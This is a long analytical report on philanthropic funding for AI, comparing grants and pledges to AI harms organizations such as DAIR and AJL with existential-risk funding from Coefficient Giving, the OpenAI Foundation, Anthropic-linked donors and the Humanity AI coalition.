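Berger's figure assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and Stan points out that it is a modeled projection, not a commitment. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, had made a similar estimate in May, putting intended giving from leading US AI firms' wealth at $37 billion a year or more. Their agreement is weak support for Berger's figure, since Berger may have drawn on the same reasoning.

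By a rough calculation, the holders of Anthropic's promised shares would raise about $25 billion a year if they sold them evenly over ten years at $83 a share. A 5 percent annual payout from the OpenAI Foundation's stake would add $6.5 billion, for a total of $31.5 billion. Without the founders' revocable pledges, the total drops to about $20 billion. Reaching $40 billion therefore requires faster giving, higher share prices or large gifts from other AI investors and staff.

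Past technology fortunes are a reason to expect slower giving. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to give with more urgency, because many believe the technology is both dangerous and transformative. Donors also need recipients who can use the money. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk's introduction to a July debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, warns that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

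### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation holds its wealth directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put its stake at 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, so a group that took its money to study OpenAI would be studying a company its donor controls.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". Resilience means technical protection against damage AI could do, much as the cybersecurity industry protects computer networks. This is closer to existential-risk funding than to work on discrimination or labor abuses, although defenses against AI-assisted hacking would also help with a present danger. It is unclear how much the foundation has paid out for resilience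 so far.

The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are better documented. The foundation launched a $50 million People-First AI Fund in 2025 and followed it with a second of the same size. On October 1, it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026) that the second fund would go to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients provide community services, run arts and cultural programs, or publish local journalism. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.

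These grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI products or none. A newsroom could even spend one on investigating OpenAI. But the foundation chose organizations "exploring how AI can help communities", so few of them are likely to spend the money on testing AI for harm.

### Rockefeller's partnership and the refusal of company money

On October 14, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation opened Cities Deliver, a $50 million program for nonprofits that help city governments use AI. It offers grants of $500,000 to $2 million for work on public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement. Applications closed on November 29.

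The partnership grew out of a 2023 meeting that Rockefeller and OpenAI organized for more than 40 civic leaders. Rockefeller then supported projects in three cities: a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro, dengue forecasts in Cali and a platform for reaching residents in Cape Town. It plans further grants to several of these projects' partners. This work may well be useful, but its purpose is to use AI in public services, which is different from investigating whether, for example, a city's benefits software wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

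Rockefeller made its grant to DAIR in 2021, two years before that meeting, so the partnership has no bearing on DAIR's founding money, but it matters for future grants. A group that refuses company money would have good reason to decline a Cities Deliver grant, because the OpenAI Foundation pays for part of the program. It could still accept a grant from Rockefeller's own endowment if Rockefeller confirmed which budget the money came from and that OpenAI had no say in awarding it.

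Even with separate budgets, if OpenAI's foundation pays for city projects that Rockefeller would have funded anyway, Rockefeller has more money left for other work, possibly including work by OpenAI's critics. A strict objector could call that indirect support from OpenAI. The more practical worry is that Rockefeller might avoid funding OpenAI's critics to protect a valuable partnership. There is no evidence that it has, and a new Rockefeller grant to an AI harms organization would count against the suspicion.

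Employee gifts raise the same problem less visibly. When an Anthropic employee on the three-for-one match gives $1,000 of shares, the company adds $3,000, so three-quarters of the donation is company money even though the donor is a private person. AI Now's rule against corporate donors seems to exclude at least the match. A small nonprofit that received the money from a donor-advised fund might not know that any of it came from Anthropic.

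### Where the gifts have gone

Most of the large gifts announced so far help organizations use AI or support causes with no connection to its harms.

| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $100 million | The two People-First AI Funds |
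| OpenAI Foundation and Rockefeller | $50 million | Cities Deliver |
| Anthropic | $50 million | Bay Area nonprofits, through the San Francisco Foundation |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards |
| AI workers | $40 million | Farmed animals |

Claude Corps, the People-First funds and Cities Deliver account for $300 million of the $630 million. Some of this spending also benefits the donor's business. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 organizations that host Claude Corps workers will each receive $10,000 and free credits for Anthropic's AI model, Claude. For 400 hosts, the cash grants total $4 million, less than 3 percent of the program's budget. A nonprofit that builds its work around Claude may become a paying customer when the credits run out. Small charities can still benefit a good deal. Gamboa describes an anti-trafficking group whose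 only government affairs employee used Claude to analyze more than 750 state policies.

The $200 million for research and action on jobs comes closest to funding work on present harms. But unemployment caused by AI is a different subject from the racial bias and worker exploitation that DAIR and AJL study. Anthropic also has a stake in how the public understands that unemployment. The $40 million for Public First Action pays for political advocacy, so it does not belong in a total of charitable grants.

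Employees' personal gifts are harder to trace. In *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, Fore (2026) reported one exception, a wave of donations for farmed animals that followed a popular technology podcast. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that the movement favors AI safety and global health. Existential-risk organizations therefore start with donors who already share their priorities. AI harms organizations would have to persuade people whose employers they criticize, and some of these organizations would refuse the money if offered it.

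### If share prices fall

The value of a pledge of shares depends on their price when they are sold. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. At that price, the company's fund, the employee program and the founders' pledges were together worth about $290 billion. At $55, they would be worth $125 billion less. Employees and founders whose shares are under lockup cannot sell to avoid such a loss, even if they have already chosen a charity.

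Pledges fixed in dollars are safer for the recipient but require more shares from the donor when prices drop. A $50 million gift takes about 600,000 Anthropic shares at $83 and 910,000 at $55. Money that a charity has already received in cash or moved into a diversified portfolio is protected from a later fall in Anthropic's price. Charities and donor-advised funds therefore have a strong reason to sell soon after the lockups end, although heavy selling next spring could push the price down.

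The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed that pledged donations can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged his fortune to effective altruist causes but lost it all, as Dina (2026) recounts in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect, because FTX was a fraud and Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. A large but partial loss is more likely than a complete one, but it could still force cuts at groups that hired staff expecting pledged money.

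Existential-risk organizations are more exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies than DAIR or AJL. If Anthropic lost value, gifts from its founders and staff would shrink, and so would any Anthropic stake that Good Ventures holds. A slump across the industry would also reduce the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. An organization funded by all of these donors would therefore have much less protection than the number of funders suggests. A serious AI accident could cut its income just as demand for its research rose. Ford and MacArthur would also lose money in a general market crash, but their grants do not depend on the value of one or two AI companies.

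## Humanity AI and earlier joint pledges by foundations

The foundations that support DAIR and AJL have twice promised to coordinate their spending on AI. In November 2023, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million. In October 2025, ten foundations, including some from the first group, launched Humanity AI with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Outsiders can trace only a small part of either sum to named recipients.

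### The 2023 pledge

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first pledge in London on November 1, 2023, the opening day of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* lists the members as Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and the Wallace Global Fund. They adopted five areas of need that Harris had identified. One was holding AI companies accountable, which included supporting efforts against racial, social and economic bias. Such bias is the main subject of AJL's work.

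The pledge had no timetable beyond "in the coming years", according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla joins philanthropic coalition* (2023). The foundations also didn't announce how much each would give, or how much they were already spending on AI. They illustrated the pledge with "ongoing work", and Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that they had already begun distributing grants. They had therefore probably planned to spend at least part of the $200 million anyway.

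The members agreed to meet in 2024 to review progress, but no public account of their spending has been found. Ford's and MacArthur's grant records for DAIR and AJL provide only limited evidence. Between the pledge and the end of 2025, the two foundations approved at most about $4 million for DAIR and AJL together. Even if all of that counted toward the pledge, it would be 2 percent of the total. The rest may have gone to other AI harms organizations or to projects that use AI for public benefit, which the pledge also covered.

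The connection with Harris drew criticism from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, which objected that the same foundations had funded groups that worked to censor conservative content online. The objection concerned the foundations' other grants, not their AI projects. Tying the pledge to one administration was also risky, and that administration left office less than 15 months later.

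### How Humanity AI works

Six members of the 2023 group also founded Humanity AI: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. The other four founders are the Mellon Foundation, the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Of the four 2023 members that did not continue to Humanity AI, Open Society had helped launch DAIR, and Democracy Fund and Heising-Simons had supported AJL.

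MacArthur and Omidyar Network chair the initiative, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Its five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The new members help explain the list, since Mellon and Doris Duke are large arts funders and Lumina works on education after high school. AI companies' accountability was a separate area in 2023 but is now divided between democracy and security. International rules are no longer a priority, and Humanity AI focuses on work in the United States.

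Each member must make grants in at least one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). A foundation could therefore meet its commitment solely by funding efforts to protect artists from AI companies that copy their work. Such copying is also a present harm, but it is far from what DAIR and AJL work on. The $500 million is best read as a very high upper limit on what such groups could receive.

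The founders want people outside the technology industry to have more say over AI. In Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, conceded that even his foundation's entire $9 billion in assets would not come close to the industry's spending. The pledge equals a quarter of the first funding round of one AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Michele Jawando, who leads Omidyar Network, hopes instead to support researchers and advocates whose work helps policymakers act. That is a sensible use of a smaller budget, because advising a legislator costs far less than building a model. AI Now, for example, gives technical advice to lawmakers, who often rely on experts from the industry.

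### How much is pooled, and how much is new

Humanity AI has not published how it divides the $500 million between its pooled fund and its members' aligned grants. By September 2026, it had announced $18 million from the pooled fund ($8 million in grants and $10 million for an open call), or 3.6 percent of the pledge.

The Packard Foundation is the only founder whose payment into the initiative is publicly known. It gave $2.3 million over 60 months to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which manages the pool. If all ten founders gave the same, the total would be $23 million, leaving $5 million for staff and further grants after the first $18 million in grants. Other founders have probably paid more than Packard, or will have to add money later. But even a pool of $50 million would leave 90 percent of the pledge in aligned grants.

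This division matters to applicants because members choose their own aligned grants, although Fast Company reported that they do so with input from the group. An applicant that Ford has turned down might find other supporters among the pool's members, but for an aligned grant it would still have to persuade an individual foundation, much as it did before Humanity AI existed.

It is even less clear how much of the money is new. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation described the whole sum as "new investments". The Associated Press's launch report, as MarketBeat carried it, used "new" for the much smaller amount that partners would pool. Neither gave the members' earlier spending on AI, and "new" may mean only that the grants are newly approved.

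The $200 million pledge from 2023 has no end date, so it can't be used to tell whether Humanity AI's $500 million, which averages $100 million a year, is an increase in annual funding. If the earlier group meant to spend its money over two years, the annual amount is unchanged. If it meant to take five years, the new annual amount is two and a half times the earlier one. Six foundations belong to both groups, and because the first pledge has no end date, a single grant made today could count toward both.

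Some of the money is probably additional. At the launch, the MacArthur Foundation was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a new program on AI and the workforce, which suggests its AI budget was growing. A firmer answer would require comparing all ten founders' AI grants before and after October 2025. Tax data for 2026 will probably not be complete until the end of 2028, more than halfway through the pledge.

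### Grants to date

MacArthur announced $10 million in aligned grants in February 2026. The pooled fund followed with its first $8 million on May 12.

| Recipient | MacArthur's aligned grants | Pooled fund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | National security; AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | $3,000,000, with a partner | Public debate about AI; AI Civics |
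| Brookings Institution | $2,000,000 | – | Advice for policymakers |
| London School of Economics | $2,000,000 | – | Global forum on AI and social science |
| Pulitzer Center | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Journalism about AI |
| New America | $1,000,000 | – | International dialogue on AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1,000,000 | – | Measuring AI's economic effects |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | – | AI infrastructure for civil society |
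| DAIR | – | $500,000 | Connecting community researchers |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | – | $500,000 | Civil rights and liberties |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | – | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for AI harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations | – | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion |
| Kinfolk Tech | – | $500,000 | Art, technology and collective memory |
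| Partnership on AI | – | $500,000 | Research with industry and civil society |
| Student Defense | – | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges adopting AI |
| TechEquity | – | $500,000 | Holding technology companies accountable |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $8,000,000 | |

The announcement of the pool's grants mentions 12 recipients, but the fullest version, from the Ford Foundation, lists only ten $500,000 grants and $3 million for AI Civics. The other two recipients are probably the organizations behind AI Civics. Data & Society, a research institute, leads the project, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America, will help bring communities together in libraries to discuss how they want AI used. The amounts are consistent with this explanation, with $5 million in the ten grants and $3 million for AI Civics.

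Other versions of the announcement are less complete. The Mellon Foundation's version lists nine of the ten $500,000 grantees, omitting the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, and doesn't include the figure of 12. Omidyar Network's version lists seven and omits DAIR, so a researcher who found only that version could conclude that DAIR had received nothing.

AJL is not on either list. MacArthur called its eight grants "representative", but they add up to exactly $10 million, so the list appears complete. AJL's $500,000 grant from MacArthur in 2026 falls outside that $10 million. MacArthur may still count it toward the $500 million, since AJL's work fits Humanity AI's aims.

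The two lists also suggest that much of the money went to groups other than AI harms organizations. AI Now, DAIR and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice received $3.5 million, or 19 percent of the $18 million. Adding the Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity and all the money for Data & Society and AI Civics raises the total to $8 million, or 44 percent. MacArthur gave an especially large share to think tanks and universities, with 60 percent of its $10 million going to Brookings, New America, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth and the London School of Economics.

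One advantage of this breadth is that a Brookings report may reach officials who would ignore a campaign group, and a library discussion may reach people who would follow neither. But it also means that the pool supports organizations with conflicting ideas about independence. It gave $500,000 both to AI Now, which refuses corporate donations, and to the Partnership on AI, in which technology companies take part.

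The pace of grantmaking is harder to defend, at least on the public record. By early December 2026, nearly 14 months into the five years, spending at a steady rate would have produced about $115 million in grants. The two lists account for $18 million. The other nine founders have probably made aligned grants that don't appear on any joint list, so the true figure is higher, perhaps much higher. Fast Company reported at the launch that Humanity AI planned to fund the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Berkeley Labor Center. Neither appears on the two lists, though either could have received an aligned grant from another member.

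Part of the delay came from setting up the organization. Humanity AI appointed its first executive director, Beth Goldberg, only in July 2026, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). Goldberg had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free technology for public purposes. That would be a tie to Big Tech under the criteria in Abdalla and Abdalla's study of academics. Her past employment gives Google no say over Humanity AI's grants, but groups that distrust Google may watch those grants more closely.

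### The $10 million open call

The open call is the pool's largest announced commitment and the first chance for groups without existing ties to the founders to apply. Humanity AI (2026) announced it on September 10 and closed applications on October 21.

Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, for up to three years. The available money would fund ten grants at the maximum or 133 at the minimum. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) sets out three overlapping tiers, from small pilots to large coalitions, but reserves no funding for any of them. Where possible, Humanity AI will pay grants upfront, which helps small groups that can't cover months of salaries in advance.

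The call covers education, labor and the economy, and humanities, arts and culture. It leaves out democracy and security, the two priorities closest to much existing work on AI harms. A project on police use of facial recognition would be hard to fit, while one on facial recognition in workplaces could qualify under labor.

Proposals must also be "community-led", which Humanity AI defines as having the people most affected by AI set the goals and drive the project. Projects can involve campaigning for rules on AI, building systems that communities control, or challenging systems that employers and institutions impose on them. Humanity AI excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI or mainly spread particular AI tools, as well as research that does not also advance community leadership and action.

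The last exclusion matters most for research groups. If a university laboratory proposed only to test whether exam-monitoring software wrongly accuses students with darker skin and publish a paper, the project would be out of scope. The same test could qualify if a student organization chose the software, helped design the test and used the results to negotiate with the university. The call specifically welcomes audits, datasets and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities.

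There is a reasonable case for this condition, because a paper that documents harm may change nothing if the people affected never see it or cannot act on it. Community partners can also point researchers to problems they would have missed. But good partnerships take time and money, and some useful questions have no obvious community to lead the work. *Gender Shades*, the facial-recognition study by Buolamwini and Gebru, would have had difficulty qualifying on its research alone, although its results gave later campaigns much of their evidence.

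DAIR's approach suits the call better than a conventional laboratory's because DAIR already works with community researchers. But its African language projects would not qualify, because proposals must focus on communities in the United States. AJL combines research with campaigning and art. Its legal status would not prevent it from applying, since the call accepts projects with a fiscal sponsor. Neither group has announced an application.

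The grants also look less flexible than most of the known funding for DAIR and AJL. Applicants request money for a particular initiative, whereas Ford and MacArthur have given both groups mainly general support. A $500,000 grant over three years would provide about $167,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two researchers and some of their expenses.

The exclusion applies only to this call. The pool's May grant to AI Now funded policy research, and members can support pure research through aligned grants. But if later calls use the same terms, research groups without community partners will continue to depend on the individual foundations.

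Humanity AI had not announced any winners or new members by early December, six weeks after the deadline. When it appointed Goldberg, it referred to a "growing number" of funding partners, but that announcement and the September one list only the original ten.

### Other joint funds

The European AI & Society Fund has a simpler structure than Humanity AI because its partners pool their money. The fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund has awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020. That is a small sum for five years, but it includes only the fund's own awards, so readers don't have to work out which of the partners' other grants to count.

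The European AI & Society Fund also makes smaller grants. In 2024 it awarded €3.5 million to 45 organizations and 14 fellows, according to its *Our impact in 2024*. Even if the fellows received nothing, that averages under €78,000 per organization, which is less than a sixth of the Humanity AI pool's standard grant in May, treating a euro as equal to a dollar. By 2025 the fund was supporting 60 organizations, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of them worked on social or environmental justice.

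The European fund puts more emphasis on sustaining existing groups, while Humanity AI's open call is aimed at newcomers. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* announced 14 renewed grants, averaging about €129,000 each, and argued that civil society needs long-term, flexible money to influence AI policy. New groups can bring in people who have been left out of AI policy, but a watchdog that loses its staff between grants loses knowledge that a newcomer may take years to acquire.

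Other joint funds are larger but have different aims. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools that help public defenders, social workers and similar staff, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Current AI, which the MacArthur Foundation helped launch, started with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The fund will support datasets and open AI systems, according to MacArthur's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. Preventing harm is one of its aims, but its partners include technology companies as well as governments and foundations.

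## How large the gap is on different measures

Existential-risk funding is larger than funding for AI harms organizations on most measures, but the ratio ranges from about 1 to more than 100. Some established groups on the two sides have nearly equal budgets, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit about 125 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI's pooled fund had granted by early December.

### Budgets of individual organizations

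The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, is close to DAIR in age. In 2024 it had revenue of $10.2 million and an operating budget of $7.2 million, according to Impala's profile *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Its revenue was 1.4 times DAIR's $7.13 million, and its budget was 4.2 times DAIR's spending of $1.70 million. Neither ratio is reliable, because DAIR's first-year accounts probably overstate its usual income and may understate its usual costs. If DAIR's true yearly costs are twice what it reported, the spending ratio falls to 2.1.

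Revenue and spending can rank two groups in opposite orders, and spending is the better guide to how much work a group does in a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) took in $1.5 million in 2024, about a fifth of DAIR's revenue, but spent $6.5 million, nearly four times as much as DAIR. It paid the difference from reserves and still had net assets of $15.2 million at the end of the year, compared with DAIR's $5.4 million.

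Data & Society is much larger than DAIR. Its *Final Financial Statements* (2026) record $6.46 million in contributions and about $71,000 in government grants for the year to May 2025. The organization's net assets fell by $65,000, so it must have spent roughly what it took in, about $6.7 million. That is within 10 percent of the Center for AI Safety's budget and slightly more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent. However, Data & Society also studies technologies other than AI.

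AJL's known grants now provide about $605,000 a year, a twelfth of the Center for AI Safety's budget. The accounts of AJL's former sponsor, Code for Science and Society, offer a rough check. Siviq's *Code for Science and Society Inc* lists 15 sponsored projects and $12.2 million of spending on them in the year to June 2024, an average of $811,000 each. AJL's known grants provided almost the same amount, $807,000 a year, in late 2023. ProPublica's *Code For Science And Society Inc* lists a salary of $180,000 for Buolamwini. An average reveals little about any one project, but nothing in these accounts suggests that AJL was much larger than its known grants imply. If AJL's budget were $811,000 a year, the Center for AI Safety's would be 9 times as large instead of 12.

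Some AI harms organizations are even smaller. TechTonic Justice, which helps low-income communities influence decisions about how AI is used, had revenue of $438,000 in 2024 and spent $182,000, according to Lucido Data's *TechTonic Justice Inc*.

The gap is far wider for the best-funded existential-risk groups. Redwood Research and DAIR were both founded in 2021. Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient provides about $35 million a year, about 24 times the $1.48 million a year from DAIR's three 2025 foundation grants. DAIR clearly has other donors, but even if it received $7.1 million in contributions every year, as it did in its first active year, Redwood's single grant would provide about five times as much.

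### Single grants

Resolution's $160 million grant is 43 times the $3.7 million DAIR started with. Both amounts were approved for new organizations. Without the $52 million that is conditional, Resolution's grant is $108 million, or 29 times DAIR's starting amount.

The yearly ratio depends on how long Resolution's grant lasts, which is unpublished. DAIR's two largest founding grants ran for 24 and 30 months, so its founding money came to at most about $1.85 million a year. If Resolution's $108 million lasts five years, it provides $21.6 million a year and the ratio is 12. If Resolution gets the full $160 million and spends it in two years, the ratio is again 43.

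Resolution's grant is also exceptional. The median Open Philanthropy AI safety grant through 2024 was about $257,000, compared with $250,000 for AJL's 13 grants with confirmed amounts and $1 million for DAIR's nine. Small awards to individuals partly explain Open Philanthropy's low median. Its average grant was $1.67 million, about twice DAIR's average of $811,000 and nearly five times AJL's $359,000. Existential-risk organizations receive more because their main funder, Open Philanthropy, makes many more grants, some of them very large.

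### Yearly pledges

Coefficient made between $351 million and $400 million in AI grants in 2025, depending on the count, which is 3.5 to 4 times Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year. If Coefficient grants the $1 billion expected for 2026, the ratio will be 10 to 1.

The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, reaches the opposite result by comparing Humanity AI's full $500 million with a single year of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. On those figures, Humanity AI is about four times as large. But its pledge covers five years, so it averages $100 million a year, about three-quarters of the roughly $130 million that bradleclerc gives for Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants. Coefficient's later count for 2025 is far higher than $130 million.

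A ratio of 3.5 or 4 probably understates the gap for AI harms organizations, because only part of Humanity AI's money goes to them. They received 19 percent of the first $18 million on a narrow count and 44 percent on a broad one. If the rest of the pledge is split the same way, between $19 million and $44 million a year will go to such work. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is 8 to 18 times that, and its 2026 forecast is 23 to 52 times. The sample behind this estimate is weak, because $18 million is less than 4 percent of the pledge and MacArthur alone chose the recipients of more than half of it.

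Coefficient's total also includes work outside a strict definition of existential risk, such as securing AI models against theft. Removing that work would narrow the gap, but Coefficient does not publish a total without it.

### Money granted so far

Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 is 56 times the $18 million that Humanity AI's pooled fund and MacArthur had together granted to named recipients by early December. The comparison is firmer with money Coefficient had already committed. Its commitments in August alone were $352 million, about 20 times the total on Humanity AI's two public lists for nearly 14 months.

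The ratio of 56 excludes any aligned grants from Humanity AI's other nine founders. They have probably made some, so the true ratio is probably lower. If each had matched MacArthur's $10 million, the total would be $108 million and the ratio would be 9. For the pooled fund alone, the ratio is 125.

The "more than $18 million" that the Ford Foundation announced in May includes the $10 million open call. Adding Ford's total to MacArthur's grants gives $28 million, but no organization has received the open call's $10 million.

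Comparing the grants by amount per year would also narrow the gap. If Coefficient's 2026 grants last two years on average and Humanity AI's last one year, the ratio is 28, half the ratio of approved amounts. Humanity AI has not published the length of its May grants, so the gap could narrow by less.

### Groups that are hard to classify

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff separate philanthropy that uses AI as a tool from philanthropy that treats AI as the problem. Money for an AI tool that diagnoses disease belongs to the first group, so it is neither AI harms funding nor existential-risk funding.

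The size of the gap depends partly on whether the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's grants count as AI harms funding. The foundation gave $73.5 million to 144 organizations in 2024, according to its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), and more than $75 million in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). Counting all of one year's grants would add about three-quarters of Humanity AI's yearly average. But the foundation's *Our Grants* lists mostly projects that put AI to use, such as maternal health platforms in Africa and flood or food-crisis warnings.

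A small part of McGovern's giving concerns AI harms. In 2025 it gave $750,000 to Amnesty International for work that includes its program on automated government, $500,000 to the ACLU Foundation for AI policy analysis and discrimination testing, $250,000 to TechTonic Justice and $200,000 to Fundación Karisma for work on digital welfare systems. Six other grants for AI governance, equity and child safety bring the total to $4 million, about 5 percent of the year's giving. A full count would be higher, but probably under $10 million.

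The Partnership on AI is hard to classify for a different reason. Its *2024 990 form* (2026) reports support for research, civil society, public engagement and policy recommendations, which could describe either kind of organization. Its foundation grants fit better with AI harms funding. *Humanity AI's First $18M*, from the grant search company Granted AI, treats the partnership's $500,000 from Humanity AI as a grant for democracy and governance. Granted AI also records $550,000 from Ford across two awards. Company contributions to the partnership belong in neither total, since they are not foundation philanthropy. Moving these foundation grants, about $1 million in all, from one side to the other would hardly change a comparison of the fields.

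The classification of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology affects the totals more. The center works mainly on national security policy, but Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists it among groups that work on AI safety governance. The grant is existential-risk funding if classified by the donor's purpose, but neither kind if classified by the center's main work. It is safest to include the grant and publish a second total without it. The grant averaged $11 million a year, more than the $9.2 million that DAIR, AJL, Data & Society and TechTonic Justice together appear to spend. If the outside count of $336 million in Open Philanthropy AI safety grants includes it, removing it would cut that count by 16 percent.

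### Estimates of existential-risk funding

Published estimates of funding for the whole existential-risk field go out of date quickly. bradleclerc estimates outside funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, less than the $168 million Coefficient later reported for its own grants that year.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* allows a fuller calculation for 2023, because it also estimates what companies, universities and governments spend.

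| Source of money in 2023 | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | $78 million | $78 million |
| Research inside AI companies | $32 million | $110 million |
| Universities and a US National Science Foundation program | $9 million | $119 million |
| British government's AI taskforce | About $125 million | $244 million |

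Including companies and governments therefore triples the total. The company estimate multiplies the likely size of each safety team by typical pay, then doubles the result to cover other costs. It ranges from $19 million to $54 million and is badly out of date, because it uses a figure of 164 employees for Anthropic. The university estimate is even less reliable, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million. The total includes all £100 million for the British taskforce, although the government did not have to spend it in one year.

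Counting company research on only one side would distort the ratio, because technology companies also employ people to study bias, as Google did when Gebru worked there. Government money also goes to both sides, and the gap does not appear in two National Science Foundation programs. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the agency committed $18 million to its first group of responsible-technology projects and $15 million of its own money to its AI safety program, to which Open Philanthropy added $5 million.

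Philanthropic grants to AI safety totaled about $505 million in 2025, based on Coefficient's own count and public estimates for the other main funders. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. That includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for AI resilience, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without that money, the total is about $1.5 billion.

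### Estimates of AI harms funding

There is no known published estimate of total funding for AI harms organizations or for AI ethics generally. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good and Also Protect the World* refers to "hundreds of millions of philanthropic dollars" for ethical AI, which is too vague to convert into a yearly amount. Almeida gives several large sums, but they include $40 million from an Open Philanthropy call for proposals. As bradleclerc observes, that call's 21 research directions leave little room for a project on racial bias, so the money should be counted as existential-risk funding.

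The best substitute is to add up funding from known sources under several definitions and compare each total with the $505 million for AI safety in 2025.

| What counts as AI harms funding | Yearly amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets of DAIR, AJL, Data & Society and TechTonic Justice | $9 million | 55 |
| 19 percent of Humanity AI's average, $4 million from McGovern and $4 million from the European AI & Society Fund | $27 million | 19 |
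| 44 percent of Humanity AI's average, $10 million from McGovern and the same European money | $58 million | 9 |
| All of Humanity AI and McGovern, the European money, and $48 million for US research and universities | $227 million | 2 |

The ratio of 55 is certainly too high because the lowest figure for AI harms funding omits the AI Now Institute and every group without public accounts. The ratio of 2 is too low because the highest figure includes art, journalism and medical software. That figure also counts multi-year university funding as one year's spending, including $30 million that the Knight Foundation promised Georgetown for an institute on ethical technology.

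The two middle definitions fit the term "AI harms organization" best, and they suggest that existential-risk funding was roughly 9 to 19 times as large as AI harms funding in 2025. These estimates leave out gifts from private donors and grants from foundations outside Humanity AI, such as Open Society and Heising-Simons. If those sources doubled the AI harms total, the ratio would be between 4 and 9. The estimates also assume that Humanity AI's members were already spending at the pledged rate in 2025, although they launched the initiative only in October.

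Including more specialist digital rights groups would change the result only modestly. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) found that even leading European groups such as EDRi and AlgorithmWatch had relatively small budgets. Organizations that came to AI from fields such as health, migration or the environment had steadier finances. Counting their entire budgets would raise the AI harms total sharply, but most of that money pays for other work.

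The gap was much smaller in the 2010s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that a single ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard had raised $26 million by 2017. AI safety spending in that year alone was estimated at $9 million, but this estimate seems to omit most of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Since the $26 million also covers several years, the two fields may have had about equal funding.

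### Double counting

The 2023 calculation above includes only half of the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety grants, because about half of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy and would otherwise be counted twice. Adding organizations' incomes to funders' grants would also count money twice. For example, the Center for AI Safety's major funders include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, both of which pass on grants that Coefficient recommends.

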